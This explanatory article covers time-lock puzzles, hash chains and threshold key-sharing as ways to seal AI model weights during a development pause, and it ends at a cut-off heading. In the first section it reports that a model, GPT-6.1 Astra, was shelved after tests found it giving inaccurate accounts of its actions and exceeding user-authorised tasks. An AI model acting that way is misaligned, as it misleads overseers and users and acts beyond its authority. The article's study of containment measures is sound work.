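# Time-lock and conditional-release cryptography for sealed AI model weights

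## What would be sealed, and what must the lock do?

Time-lock and conditional-release cryptography is a family of methods for encrypting data so that nobody can read it until a set time has passed or a stated condition holds. Timothy May, an engineer, raised the idea in February 1993 on the Cypherpunks mailing list, which he had joined early and which was for people who wanted to protect privacy with cryptography. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) gave the goal its standard form, which is to encrypt a message so that no one, not even the sender, can decrypt it before a predetermined amount of time has passed. They had modest uses in mind, such as sealing an auction bid until bidding closes, locking up a diary for fifty years, or letting a homeowner hand over a stack of digital mortgage payments that become spendable one month at a time.

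An AI model is a much larger candidate. Suppose a developer has a finished model and joins a pause that covers it, meaning an agreement to stop building or releasing more capable systems for a while. The developer could encrypt the model so that nobody, itself included, can run it until the pause is over. It is unclear whether such a seal could carry out the terms on which the pause ends, or would only move trust from the developer to whoever holds the keys and judges the conditions. No laboratory or government is known to have sealed a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) in this way, so the evidence has to come from the cryptography and from smaller uses of it.

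### The model as a file

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the system performs well. They are stored in one or more files. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, train it further or copy it. Copying leaves the original in place, so a theft may go unnoticed.

A developer that wants such a file out of use could delete it. Deletion works if no copy survives, but it throws away the product of a training run, which is very expensive for a frontier model, and researchers might later want to study the file. The developer could instead keep the file behind access controls, limit which staff may touch it, and encrypt the disks under keys the company holds. These measures cost little, but the company can undo them as soon as it changes its mind. A seal is meant to keep the file while preventing everyone from reading it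 for a period. The developer could still use its training data and code to build a similar model.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 shows how a company ordinarily guards a model. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests then found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor, including inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and a tendency to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026).

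OpenAI withheld the model from its customers but kept its own access. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language account that draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI planned to use the model's base for further rounds of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and for new models in the GPT-6 series. The company also planned to research the root causes of the faults. This training and research would require readable weights.

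OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. Bloomberg did not report whether the new model grew out of the 6.1 base. If OpenAI had sealed that base in September, it would have stopped the planned repair work as well as the release. This drawback matters most to a developer that thinks its model is fixable. Sealing makes more sense for a model that its owner, or the other parties to an agreement, want entirely out of use for a time.

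### Why the lock goes on the key

The basic tool is symmetric encryption, in which one secret key both encrypts and decrypts. Write $M$ for the weights file, $K$ for the key and $C$ for the ciphertext, the unreadable file that results:

$$C = E(K, M), \qquad M = D(K, C).$$

The only known general attack on a good modern cipher with a 256-bit key is to guess the key, and there are $2^{256}$ possible keys. A billion machines, each trying a billion keys a second, would need about $2 \times 10^{51}$ years on average to find the right one. So an attacker will try to get the key some other way.

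A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up $2 \times 10^{12}$ bytes, or 2 terabytes. That is more than sixty billion times the size of the 32-byte key that decrypts it. Because the lock only has to protect the key, any lock that can hold 32 bytes is enough to seal the model.

In envelope encryption, the developer encrypts the weights once under a random *content key*, then locks the content key by some other means and stores the locked key beside the ciphertext. Both of the schemes that Rivest and colleagues proposed have this form. In their puzzle, a conventional cipher protects the message under $K$, and only $K$ goes inside the puzzle. In their alternative, the user splits $K$ into shares and has each of several trusted agents encrypt one share under a secret that the agent will publish on the release date. The user then publishes the encrypted shares with the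 ciphertext, so the agents don't have to store anything for the user. May had earlier discussed having the agents store the shares themselves, and Rivest and colleagues pointed out that shares of $K$ take up less room than shares of the message. In standard secret sharing each share is as long as the secret, so ten agents would need 20 terabytes in total to store shares of the weights file, but only 320 bytes to store shares of the key.

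Because the lock only has to protect a 32-byte key, it does not get harder to build as models grow. But the key fits on a slip of paper, and a person who learns it can open every copy of the ciphertext. Nobody can make that person forget it. The ciphertext needs much less protection from readers, though somebody has to preserve it, and a developer might still guard it as a second barrier in case the key leaks.

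The developer generates the content key, so it can read everything at first. In the time-lock puzzle of Rivest and colleagues, the maker erases the secret values used to create the puzzle. A developer would likewise have to erase the content key and the unencrypted weights. Cryptography cannot enforce this erasure, and anyone with a surviving copy of the unencrypted weights could use them without opening the lock, however strong it was.

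Other standard tools do the work around the content key.

- **Public and private keys** come in matched pairs. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, and only the holder of the private key can decrypt. The method is slow and takes small inputs: with RSA, a common system, a 2,048-bit key handles less than 256 bytes at a time, so a 2-terabyte file would need around eight billion separate operations. A content key needs one. A developer can thus lock the content key to a key-holder on another continent without first sharing a secret with them.
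- **A digital signature** uses the same kind of pair the other way round. The holder of the private key signs a statement, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the text. An order to release a key could take this form.
- **A hash** is a short fingerprint of a file, often 32 bytes, that anyone can recompute. Changing a single bit of the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. The parties to a pause could write the hash of the ciphertext into their agreement and check years later that the file in storage is the same one.

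A hash identifies a file without revealing its contents. Rivest and colleagues noted a similar limitation in their own scheme, where an observer who sees the published material cannot tell whether it encrypts a particular message or junk.

### Whom the lock must bind

The first party is the developer, which has the most to gain from its own model and whose reasons for restraint can weaken when money runs short, a competitor pulls ahead or new managers take over. If the developer can still open the lock alone, the arrangement is just a more complicated form of ordinary guarding. This is why the words "not even the sender" matter in the definition of timed release.

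Insiders are a separate problem, because an employee can break a promise that the company itself keeps. An engineer may copy the weights before they are sealed, or may later work for an institution that holds part of the key. Outside thieves can't read the ciphertext without the key, so they must steal the key or have taken the plain weights earlier. If the model is date-locked, they can also steal the ciphertext and wait until the release date, when they can decrypt it even if the owner has since changed its mind.

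Unlike any of these, a government can use a court order or an emergency law to compel any company, key-holder or data centre in its territory to help open the seal. This fails if nobody there is able to open it, but if enough of the key-holders live under one government, that government in effect holds the key. Governments may also want to *prevent* an opening that the agreement allows, and they can use the same powers to do so.

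Rival signatories, the other companies or states that have accepted the pause, each want assurance that the others are not secretly running sealed models. Each might also benefit if a competitor's model stayed sealed after its own had been opened. A lock for a pause therefore has to withstand attempts to open it too early or keep it closed too long, and the same party may want either at different times.

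These pressures produce two kinds of failure. In an *early opening*, someone reads the weights before the terms allow it. In a *failed opening*, the weights stay unreadable after the terms allow access, either permanently or for a long time.

In 2010 WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, risked both early disclosure and no disclosure when it released a 1.4-gigabyte "insurance file" encrypted under a 256-bit key. Thousands of people downloaded it. According to the essay *Time-lock encryption*, people generally assumed that supporters held copies of the key and would publish it if something happened to Julian Assange, WikiLeaks' founder. The cipher was sound, but it could not prevent any one of those supporters from turning against WikiLeaks and publishing the key at once. If there was only one supporter with the key, it also could not prevent that person from losing it or deciding never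 to send it.

The agents in the 1996 scheme have the same two weaknesses. Rivest and colleagues expected that some might sell their secrets early and that others might die or disappear. They therefore had the user split the key so that rebuilding it requires the published secrets of a chosen number of agents, called the threshold. The message stays secret as long as fewer agents than the threshold are corrupt, and it becomes readable on time as long as at least that many agents are still around.

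Raising the threshold, the number of agents needed to open the lock, makes theft harder but increases the risk of losing the model. If all ten agents must take part, a thief has to corrupt every one of them, but the model is lost if a single agent dies. If any two of the ten are enough, the model survives the loss of the other eight, but two agents can conspire to open it. Spare keys involve the same tradeoff, because each one protects against a failed opening but is also another key that can be stolen.

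Nobody can undo an early opening once copies of the weights have spread. If the lock fails to open, the owner loses the model or has to pay to train another, which is a heavy but limited loss. A developer that seals a model because it believes the model is dangerous should therefore accept a fair amount of risk that the lock fails to open in order to reduce the risk that it opens early. A developer that seals its model only because its rivals insist will want the opposite, and the two would have to agree on a threshold.

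### A date or a condition

A lock can wait for a date or for a condition, and these are different technical problems.

Release on a date requires no judgement, because everyone can agree on what 1 January 2030 means and the day arrives whatever the parties do. But a ciphertext contains no clock, and Rivest and colleagues saw two ways to supply one. The first is a puzzle, which replaces calendar time with a computation that takes roughly that long. The second is to have trusted agents check a real clock and release what they hold when the date arrives. May had favoured agents, but *Time-lock encryption* criticises him for leaving trust to the legal system and relying on legal privilege and economic incentives to keep the keys private.

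A lock that depends only on a date suits a pause badly in one respect, because the parties must choose the date at the beginning, when they know least about how long the work will take. The lock will open on that date even if the hazard is still there.

A condition could follow the reason for the pause more closely, such as a safety test being passed or a group of states voting to resume. But the lock would then need a source of information about events in the world. *Time-lock encryption* illustrates this with the WikiLeaks case, where no piece of abstract mathematics could detect an assassination. Using a future fact as the key, such as next year's share prices, does not work either, because the person encrypting the file does not know it yet. A fact that is already public would let anyone open the file today, and if the person encrypting invents a secret to publish later, they hold the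 key in the meantime. Witness encryption, in which a valid proof of a stated mathematical claim serves as the key, is an attempt to avoid these problems.

Some natural release conditions cannot be tested while a model is sealed. OpenAI's complaint about GPT-6.1 Astra concerned whether the model kept within its authority and reported its actions truthfully. Nobody can run a sealed model to see whether it has improved, and its weights do not change in storage, so the condition would have to concern something outside the file, such as better monitoring or results from other models.

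OpenAI did set itself an outside condition that autumn, for a different purpose. In the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it paused training of its most advanced models, and NPR quoted its promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Bloomberg reported that training had restarted by November, after the company cut off the models' internet access. OpenAI both wrote the condition and decided that it had met it. To build such a condition into a cryptographic lock, the parties would have to name someone else to make the decision and express it in a form that a machine can check, such as a signed statement. The lock could then verify the signature but not whether the safeguards were adequate.

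## How does a time-lock puzzle work?

A time-lock puzzle hides the content key behind a long calculation. The puzzle has to be quick to make but slow to solve, even for someone with a warehouse full of computers.

### Why a short key does not work

The obvious design is to encrypt the weights under a key short enough to find by trying every possibility. The cryptographer Ralph Merkle first suggested puzzles of this kind, and Rivest and colleagues worked out how long the key should be. If a computer tests $S$ keys a second and the lock should last $T$ seconds, the key needs about $\log_2(2ST)$ bits. At a million tests a second, a thirty-day lock needs a key of about 42 bits.

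But a solver can split the search evenly among many machines. With a thousand machines, the thirty days shrink to about 43 minutes. Thirty days is also only an average. Trying every key takes sixty days, and the right one may turn up at any point, so a solver with one machine has a one in sixty chance of finding it on the first day.

*Time-lock encryption* considers partly fixing this by requiring a hundred short keys instead of one. A solver is very unlikely to get lucky on all hundred, so the solving time becomes predictable. But someone with a thousand machines still opens the file about a thousand times sooner than someone with one.

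Rivest and colleagues therefore wanted a calculation in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. They compared solving it to having a baby, which two women cannot do in four and a half months.

### Hiding the key behind repeated squaring

Their puzzle uses modular arithmetic, in which one keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $n$. The maker proceeds as follows.

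1. Choose two large random primes, $p$ and $q$, and multiply them to get $n = pq$. Also compute $\varphi(n) = (p-1)(q-1)$, which will provide a shortcut.
2. Estimate $S$, the number of squarings modulo $n$ that a solver can do in a second. For a lock of $T$ seconds, set $t = TS$.
3. Choose a random content key $K$ and encrypt the file with it.
4. Choose a number $a$ between 1 and $n$, and hide the key by computing

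$$C_K = K + a^{2^t} \bmod n.$$

5. Publish $n$, $a$, $t$, $C_K$ and the encrypted file, and erase everything else.

To recover $K$, a solver must compute $a^{2^t} \bmod n$ and subtract it from $C_K$. Squaring a power of $a$ doubles its exponent, so repeated squaring starting from $a$ gives $a^2$, then $a^4$, then $a^8$, and reaches $a^{2^t}$ after $t$ squarings.

Take $p = 11$ and $q = 23$, so that $n = 253$, with $a = 2$ and $t = 10$. The solver squares ten times and keeps the remainder each time:

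$$2 \to 4 \to 16 \to 3 \to 9 \to 81 \to 236 \to 36 \to 31 \to 202 \to 71.$$

The 3 appears because $16^2 = 256$, which is 3 more than 253. If the key is $K = 100$, the maker publishes $100 + 71 = 171$. A solver who reaches 71 subtracts it from 171 to get the key.

The maker can get to 71 without the ten squarings. By a theorem of Euler's, $a^{\varphi(n)}$ leaves remainder 1 modulo $n$ whenever $a$ and $n$ have no common factor. Here $\varphi(n) = 10 \times 22 = 220$, so multiplying by $2^{220}$ changes nothing, and the maker can take multiples of 220 off the exponent. Ten squarings lead to the exponent $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, which is four times 220 with 144 left over. The maker therefore computes

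$$2^{144} = 2^{128} \times 2^{16} \equiv 36 \times 9 = 324 \equiv 71 \pmod{253}.$$

That takes seven squarings and one multiplication, which is only slightly less work than ten squarings. The difference is much larger at full size. If a solver can do a million squarings a second, a thirty-day lock needs about 2.6 trillion of them. If $n$ has 2,048 bits, the reduced exponent has at most 2,048 bits, so the maker needs at most about 4,100 multiplications, plus about forty squarings to find the reduced exponent. Doubling the length of the lock doubles the solver's work but adds only about one squaring to the maker's.

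The number 253 is easy to factor, but nobody knows a practical way for today's computers to factor a well-chosen $n$ of 2,048 bits. Without the factors, a solver can't use the shortcut. Finding $\varphi(n)$ some other way would be no easier than factoring $n$, because anyone who has $\varphi(n)$ can work out $p$ and $q$. In the example, the two primes add up to $253 - 220 + 1 = 34$, and only 11 and 23 add up to 34 and multiply to 253.

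The maker has to erase the primes, the reduced exponent and the final value, because a developer that keeps any of them can open its own lock at any time. Dividing the modulus by either prime gives the other. The reduced exponent, 144 in the example, gives the final value in a few multiplications, and the final value, 71, gives the key by subtraction.

### What is assumed but not proved

The security claim is that, without the factors of $n$, nobody can compute $a^{2^t} \bmod n$ in substantially fewer than $t$ successive steps, no matter how many processors they use. Rivest and colleagues wrote only that repeated squaring "seems" to be sequential and that they knew of no obvious way to do much of it in parallel. Nearly thirty years later, *Optimization Modulo Integer Linear-Exponential Programs* (2025) still calls the claim a conjecture.

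A good reason to believe this is that multiplying two powers of $a$ can at most double the largest exponent reached so far. Getting from exponent 1 to exponent $2^t$ this way therefore takes $t$ rounds, even with unlimited processors. Many other large products do speed up with more processors. For example, one can multiply a thousand numbers in ten rounds by multiplying them in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on.

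A solver who wants to finish sooner must find a smaller exponent that gives the same answer, as 144 does for 1,024. These two exponents differ by 880, which is four times $\varphi(n)$, and there is a fast method for factoring $n$ from any multiple of $\varphi(n)$. So a solver who saves steps in this way can also factor $n$.

Katz, Loss and Xu, in *On the Security of Time-Lock Puzzles and Timed Commitments*, made this kind of argument precise for a standard variant of the puzzle. They proved that saving even one step out of $t$ is as hard as factoring for solvers that build every new value by multiplying two earlier ones or inverting one. Rotem and Segev (2020), in *Generically Speeding-Up Repeated Squaring is Equivalent to Factoring*, proved a similar result for solvers that can add as well as multiply. Their result holds even if the solver has time to prepare before seeing the puzzle.

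Both results restrict what the solver may do. A real computer can exploit patterns in a number's digits, and neither proof rules out a shortcut found that way. Katz and colleagues also showed that their argument fails under a looser restriction, where the solver must show how its answer relates to the starting values but not each step in between. In that setting, no proof can show that repeated squaring is hard because factoring is hard, unless factoring is in fact easy. Someone might therefore find a faster way to do repeated squaring even if factoring stays hard.

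Katz and colleagues proved that the final value is hard to compute, but they could not extend the proof to show that it is hard to tell from a random number. A working lock needs this stronger property. A 256-bit key is much shorter than a 2,048-bit $n$, so the published sum $C_K$ already reveals most of the leading digits of the final value. The key stays hidden only if the remaining digits look random to anyone who hasn't done the squarings.

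A proof, without any assumptions, that a time-lock puzzle is secure is a long way off. *Time-Lock Puzzles from Randomized Encodings* (Bitansky, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2015) points out that if time-lock puzzles exist, then some problems that one computer can solve in reasonable time cannot be solved drastically faster by adding processors. Most computer scientists expect this to be true, but nobody has proved it, and such a proof of security would have to prove it too.

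Most of the field nonetheless depends on this one conjecture. Lai and Malavolta (2024) call it a single point of failure for virtually all efficient schemes of this type, and add that it does not hold against an attacker with a quantum computer.

### Chained hashes

A maker who distrusts squaring can use a hash function instead. The output of a good hash looks random, and the only known way to get it is to compute it. *Time-lock encryption* describes a simple lock based on this. The maker hashes a random starting value, called a seed, then keeps hashing each result for a month. The maker locks the content key with the last hash and publishes the locked key and the seed. A solver has to repeat the whole month of hashing to unlock the key.

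This puzzle contains no secret primes, so a solver can't get around the work by factoring. But the maker has no shortcut either, and must spend a month computing to make a puzzle that takes a month to solve.

The maker can save time by running many chains at once. Suppose 60 processors each start from a different seed and hash for a month. The maker uses the final hash of the first chain to encrypt the second seed, the final hash of the second to encrypt the third seed, and so on. The maker then uses the last chain's final hash to encrypt the content key, and publishes the first seed, the 59 encrypted seeds and the encrypted content key, which together take less than 2 kilobytes.

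A solver can read only the first seed. It takes a month of hashing to uncover the second, another month to uncover the third, and five years to reach the key. Even a million processors would not help, because the solver cannot start a chain until the previous one is finished. The maker's 60 processors therefore took one month to produce a lock that takes 60 months to open.

A developer with a large computing cluster can afford this, but the computation needed grows with the length of the lock. A five-year squaring puzzle would take its maker a fraction of a second to create. This estimate also assumes that the maker's processors are as fast as the solver's. If the solver has a chip that hashes ten times faster, the five-year lock lasts six months. *Time-lock encryption* suggests SHA-256, the hash used in Bitcoin, because companies have already spent heavily on chips for it, so an unexpectedly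 faster chip is less likely. The same essay advises against relying on the method without a cryptographer's proof that it is secure.

### What hashes alone can and cannot do

Something close to that proof appears in *Time-Lock Puzzles in the Random Oracle Model* (Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan, 2011), which studies puzzles built from an idealised hash. The paper treats the hash as a sealed box that returns a random output for each new input and the same output whenever that input is repeated. It measures effort only by the number of queries to the hash.

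In this setting they proved that chaining hashes can make a time-lock puzzle. Their puzzle hides a series of $n$ values, each masked by the hash of the one before it. The maker knows all the values and can ask all $n$ questions at once. The solver needs $n$ successive rounds, unless it makes an astronomical number of guesses. Replacing each question with a run of $d$ successive hashes multiplies the time for both sides by $d$ without enlarging the puzzle. The 60-chain lock uses the same design, with $n = 60$ and $d$ equal to the number of hashes computed in a month.

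They also proved that the maker has to do the work in any design. If making a puzzle takes $n$ questions in total, an attacker with enough processors can solve it in about $n$ rounds, even if the honest method takes a million rounds.

The attacker runs the honest solving method repeatedly, making up the hash's outputs instead of computing them. After each run, the attacker computes the real hash of every input that came up, all in parallel, and uses the true outputs in later runs. The puzzle depends only on the $n$ inputs its maker hashed, so at most $n$ runs can involve one of those inputs that the attacker has not already looked up. In every other run, the made-up outputs work as well as real ones, and the method succeeds as often as it would with the real hash.

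The attacker cannot tell which runs these are, so they do enough runs that a randomly chosen one is probably good. Suppose the maker asked 100 questions, the honest method needs a million, and the attacker accepts a 10 per cent chance of failure. Then a thousand rounds are enough, with up to a billion questions in all. A more elaborate attack needs only 100 rounds, but it may take an impractical amount of computation besides the questions.

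An attacker couldn't simply use this method to open a real hash puzzle early, because the count covers only questions to the real hash. The attacker must also run every rehearsal from beginning to end, and in the simpler version the rehearsals together take far longer than solving the puzzle honestly. The result limits what anyone can prove. A maker who wants a long lock for little work, with a proof that it holds, needs more than a hash that behaves randomly, such as the pair of secret primes in the squaring puzzle.

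### Puzzles from encoded programs

Bitansky and colleagues built a time-lock puzzle from another ingredient, a *randomized encoding*, which turns a program and its input into a scrambled form that reveals only the output. Their puzzle encodes a program that idles for $t$ steps and then prints the key.

This should be secure because anyone who could open such puzzles early could also speed up any yes-or-no problem that takes $t$ successive steps. They could write a program that solves the problem and prints one of two keys depending on the answer, then encode that program. The encoding hides everything except the output, so it looks just like an ordinary puzzle containing that key. Opening it early would reveal which key was inside, and therefore the answer, in much less than $t$ steps. The puzzle is therefore secure if there is at least one problem, not necessarily squaring, that parallel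 processors can't speed up in this way.

The encoding is hard to make quickly. Bitansky and colleagues needed *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that always give the same outputs. According to *Time-lock encryption*, obfuscation was computationally impractical as of 2017. Bitansky and colleagues also gave a version that uses cryptography that is much more standard, but its puzzle grows in proportion to $t$. Even at one byte per step, a puzzle of 2.6 trillion steps would be larger than the 2-terabyte weights file it was meant to protect.

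In *Time-Lock Puzzles from Lattices*, Agrawal, Malavolta and Zhang (2025) avoid obfuscation by relying on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Abusalah and Avitabile report in *Black-Box Timed Commitments from Time-Lock Puzzles* that the time needed to make one of these puzzles grows with the square root of $t$, or much more slowly if everyone shares random data generated once in advance. They describe the construction as plausibly secure against quantum computers. It gives designers an alternative if repeated squaring fails, though squaring remains the main practical candidate.

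### The clock runs only while someone computes

All these puzzles fix a number of steps, and the maker has to guess how long the steps will take. Rivest and colleagues acknowledged that a faster chip would finish sooner, but they expected the differences to be modest because in 1996 an ordinary customer could buy a processor nearly as fast as anything an intelligence agency had. Where exact timing mattered, they recommended trusted agents instead. In *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles*, Sayadi, Jin and colleagues (2026) call the existing schemes "step-lock" puzzles because they fix the number of steps, not the time. They cite a puzzle that Rivest set in 1999 to last 35 years, which solvers opened in 20.

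The solver also needs a way to detect mistakes, since one wrong squaring spoils every later one. *Time-lock encryption* quotes a check proposed by Adi Shamir, one of the puzzle's three inventors. The solver picks a small prime $c$ and works modulo $c \times n$ instead of $n$. With $c = 7$ in the earlier example, the value after six squarings is 1,248. Modulo 253 this is 236, as before, and modulo 7 it is 2. The solver can calculate directly that $2^{64}$ is also 2 modulo 7, so the squarings so far are very probably correct. In practice $c$ would have about 50 bits, and an error would almost never go undetected.

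Abusalah and Avitabile note that a time-lock puzzle does not come with a way for the solver to tell whether its maker built it honestly. A rival signatory could spend years squaring and end up with a meaningless number.

Rivest and colleagues stressed that a computer must keep squaring continuously until the puzzle is solved, so the puzzle does not simply become solvable at a given time. Suppose a developer sealed a model behind a ten-year puzzle in January 2027 and nobody began solving it until January 2032. The weights would become readable around January 2042, or a little earlier if computers had improved in the meantime. If nobody ever began, the weights would stay sealed. Because a ten-year puzzle ties up a machine for ten years, Rivest and colleagues thought their method might be best suited to puzzles that take less than a month to solve.

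## Can a puzzle be set to last for years?

For the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science in April 1999, Ron Rivest, one of the three inventors of the squaring puzzle, made a puzzle that he meant to last another 35 years. Whoever solved it would open a time capsule of computing history, with contributions from Bill Gates and Tim Berners-Lee. Two groups solved it in the spring of 2019, one after about three years of computing and the other after two months.

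### How Rivest chose the number

The LCS35 puzzle starts from 2 and requires 79,685,186,856,218 successive squarings modulo a 2,048-bit $n$. Rivest later explained this number in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. He estimated that a Java program in 1999 could do about 3,000 squarings a second, or 94.6 billion a year. At that speed the puzzle would have taken about 840 years. He reduced this to 35 years by assuming computers would become 13 times faster by 2012 and another five times faster by 2034. According to a Boston Globe report summarised by MIT News, he also assumed the solver would replace the computer every year with the next fastest model.

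The lock's length therefore depended almost entirely on a forecast of chip speeds. If the forecast had been right, a solver who waited until 2012 to start would have finished less than a year after one who started in 1999, because the early machines would have done little of the work.

According to The Register's *Self-taught Belgian bloke cracks crypto conundrum* (2019), Rivest took his figures from a semiconductor industry roadmap that projected clock rates of about 10 GHz by 2012. Clock rates stalled well short of that, mainly because of heat. Because of the stall, *Time-lock encryption* suggested in 2013 that the puzzle would last far longer than 35 years.

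### Two solutions within a month

Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, came across the puzzle in 2015. He used GMP, a free library for arithmetic on very large numbers, instead of Rivest's Java code, and ran the computation on one core of a home computer with an Intel Core i7-6700 processor. He solved the puzzle on 15 April 2019.

Accounts differ on how long this took. MIT CSAIL's announcement, *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, gives three and a half years. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, gives "3 years + 3 months of computation", which is the better figure for calculating speed. WIRED's *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle* reports that the machine stopped for holidays and power cuts, which may explain the difference.

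Over three years and three months, Fabrot's computer averaged about 777,000 squarings a second, roughly 260 times the speed of the Java program and about 13 times the speed Rivest had forecast for those years. Some of the gap probably existed in 1999, because Rivest had based his estimate on slow software.

The day after Fabrot wrote to MIT, a team called Cryptophage wrote that it would have the answer in a few weeks. Simon Peffers of the company Supranational led the team, which used a squaring method by Erdinç Öztürk of Sabancı University. They ran it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure for a particular task. They began in mid-March and finished on 10 May, after about 61 days.

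This made the FPGA nearly 20 times faster than Fabrot's processor. Peffers told The Register it was about ten times faster, but apparently meant faster than a high-end processor. A custom chip, whose circuits are fixed at the factory, could be faster still. *Time-lock encryption* estimates that one running the same kind of design might take six days.

Rivest told MIT CSAIL that the challenge of doing 80 trillion squarings "remains unbroken", but that the resources needed for each squaring had fallen much further than he predicted. Neither solver found a way to skip steps. This mildly supports the conjecture that repeated squaring is sequential, but it also shows that it is hard to predict how many years a given number of squarings will take.

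In his talk, Rivest joked that he had been "within a factor of two", because the puzzle had lasted 20 of its intended 35 years. But the people who eventually solved it weren't working on it for most of that time. If a puzzle sealed a frontier model, many people would start solving it the day they got the file.

### How a chip speeds up one squaring

Each squaring needs the result of the one before it, but the arithmetic inside a single squaring can be split up. To square a 2,048-bit number, a computer cuts it into pieces, multiplies the pieces in pairs, adds up the results in columns and finds the remainder modulo $n$. An ordinary processor does only a few of these multiplications at a time, while an FPGA can have hundreds or thousands of small circuits working on them at once.

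The additions are harder to speed up, because a carry can travel the whole length of the number, as in $999{,}999 + 1$. *Really low latency multipliers and cryptographic puzzles*, by an engineer at the trading firm Jane Street, explains how Öztürk's design avoids this. Each 16-bit piece gets a spare bit to absorb the carry, so a carry only has to reach the neighbouring piece. The design also stores precomputed remainders, which turns most of the final division into looking up numbers and adding them.

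In late 2019 the VDF Alliance, a group interested in slow calculations whose results are quick to check, held a contest to find the fastest squaring hardware, using a 1,024-bit modulus, half the length of Rivest's. Eric Pearson's design did one squaring in 25.2 billionths of a second on a type of FPGA that anyone could rent from Amazon for less than $3 an hour, or under $4,500 for two months. A solver therefore does not need a government's budget to get most of this advantage.

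*Scalable Time-Lock Puzzle* (2023) compares Pearson's design with eight ordinary machines, including laptops and rented cloud servers. At 1,024 bits, the ordinary machines performed between 1.2 million and 2.3 million squarings a second, and Pearson's FPGA performed 38 million. Rivest and colleagues expected in 1996 that a solver's budget would make little difference. This still holds among ordinary processors, whose speeds differ by less than a factor of two, but the specialised hardware was 17 to 32 times faster.

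It is unclear how much faster squaring can get. In the GMP mailing list thread *GMP used during 3 and a half years to solve MIT's LCS35*, Åberg (2019) pointed out that a chip doing one squaring per tick of a 4 GHz clock would solve LCS35 in hours. Laurent Desnogues, another list member, doubted that anyone could design such a chip.

### Setting a five-year lock

If the parties to a five-year pause set their puzzle to take five years on a processor like Fabrot's, someone with Cryptophage's hardware could open it in about three months. If they set it to take five years on Cryptophage's hardware instead, a processor like Fabrot's would need about a century. The table adds a custom chip, using the six-day estimate.

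| Puzzle set to last five years on | Ordinary processor core | FPGA | Custom chip (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor core | 5 years | 3 months | 9 days |
| FPGA | about 100 years | 5 years | 6 months |
| Custom chip | about 1,000 years | about 50 years | 5 years |

Since nobody can undo an early opening, a developer that thinks its model is dangerous should set the puzzle for the fastest hardware anyone might have. *Verifiable Homomorphic Linear Combinations in Multi-Instance Time-Lock Puzzles* (Abadi, 2024) treats this as standard and multiplies the intended delay by the number of squarings per second the best-equipped solver can do. But then the parties need hardware nearly as fast to read the weights on time. They could build a fast chip together before sealing the model and agree to use it for the opening.

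Whoever sets a time-lock puzzle must fix the number of squarings at the start, so faster chips that appear later can shorten the delay. A solver can switch machines partway through by copying the latest value across. Someone who spent two years on a five-year puzzle and then obtained a chip ten times faster would finish the remaining three years of work in less than four months. Sayadi and colleagues try to avoid this problem by tying the delay to one device.

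Whoever has the fastest chip can also read the weights first, and perhaps alone. Fabrot told only close friends what he was doing because he feared someone with a faster processor would overtake him. A company or government trying to open a rival's model would have even more reason to keep its work secret.

Rivest designed his next puzzle, CSAIL2019, to allow for much faster hardware. It requires $2^{56}$ squarings, about 900 times as many as LCS35, and uses a 3,072-bit modulus, according to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019). MIT CSAIL expects it to last at least 15 years, according to its *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*. Solving it in 15 years would take an average of about 150 million squarings a second, ten times the speed of Cryptophage's FPGA and with a longer modulus. Fabrot's computer would need about 3,000 years, even if the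 longer modulus did not slow it down.

If nobody has solved the puzzle by 2034, MIT's director will open the new time capsule anyway, so a puzzle that proves too hard won't keep it sealed indefinitely. A sealed model could have a similar fallback only if someone kept a key, and the puzzle was meant to make that unnecessary.

### Measuring speed with prizes

The parties could try to find out how fast the best solvers are before choosing the number of squarings. *Time-lock encryption* describes a proposal that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made at a workshop in 2016. Someone would publish several puzzles, each hiding the key to a large sum of digital money. Solvers would compete for the money, and the dates when it moved would show how long they took. If someone solved a puzzle in six days that was meant to last thirty, their hardware would be at least five times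 faster than the puzzle's maker had assumed.

CSAIL2019 includes smaller puzzles that could serve as benchmarks. MIT accepts solutions to versions with $2^{28}$ squarings, $2^{29}$ and so on up to $2^{55}$, each twice as long as the one before. The version with $2^{46}$ squarings is close to LCS35 in length, though its modulus is larger. Prize money would give chip designers a reason to solve these puzzles as quickly as possible.

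A claimed prize proves that a certain speed is possible, but an unclaimed one is much weaker evidence that it is impossible, because the owners of the fastest machine may not want the money. *Time-lock encryption* makes this point about governments. It applies equally to an AI company that wants a competitor's model, which might give up a large prize to keep its chip secret.

The prizes would also have to continue during the pause, since hardware keeps improving. If a test puzzle were solved unexpectedly fast in the second year, the parties would learn that the seal was going to open early, but they could not lengthen a puzzle that others had already copied. Prizes are therefore most useful before the sealing, to rule out estimates that are obviously too low.

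### A lock for weeks

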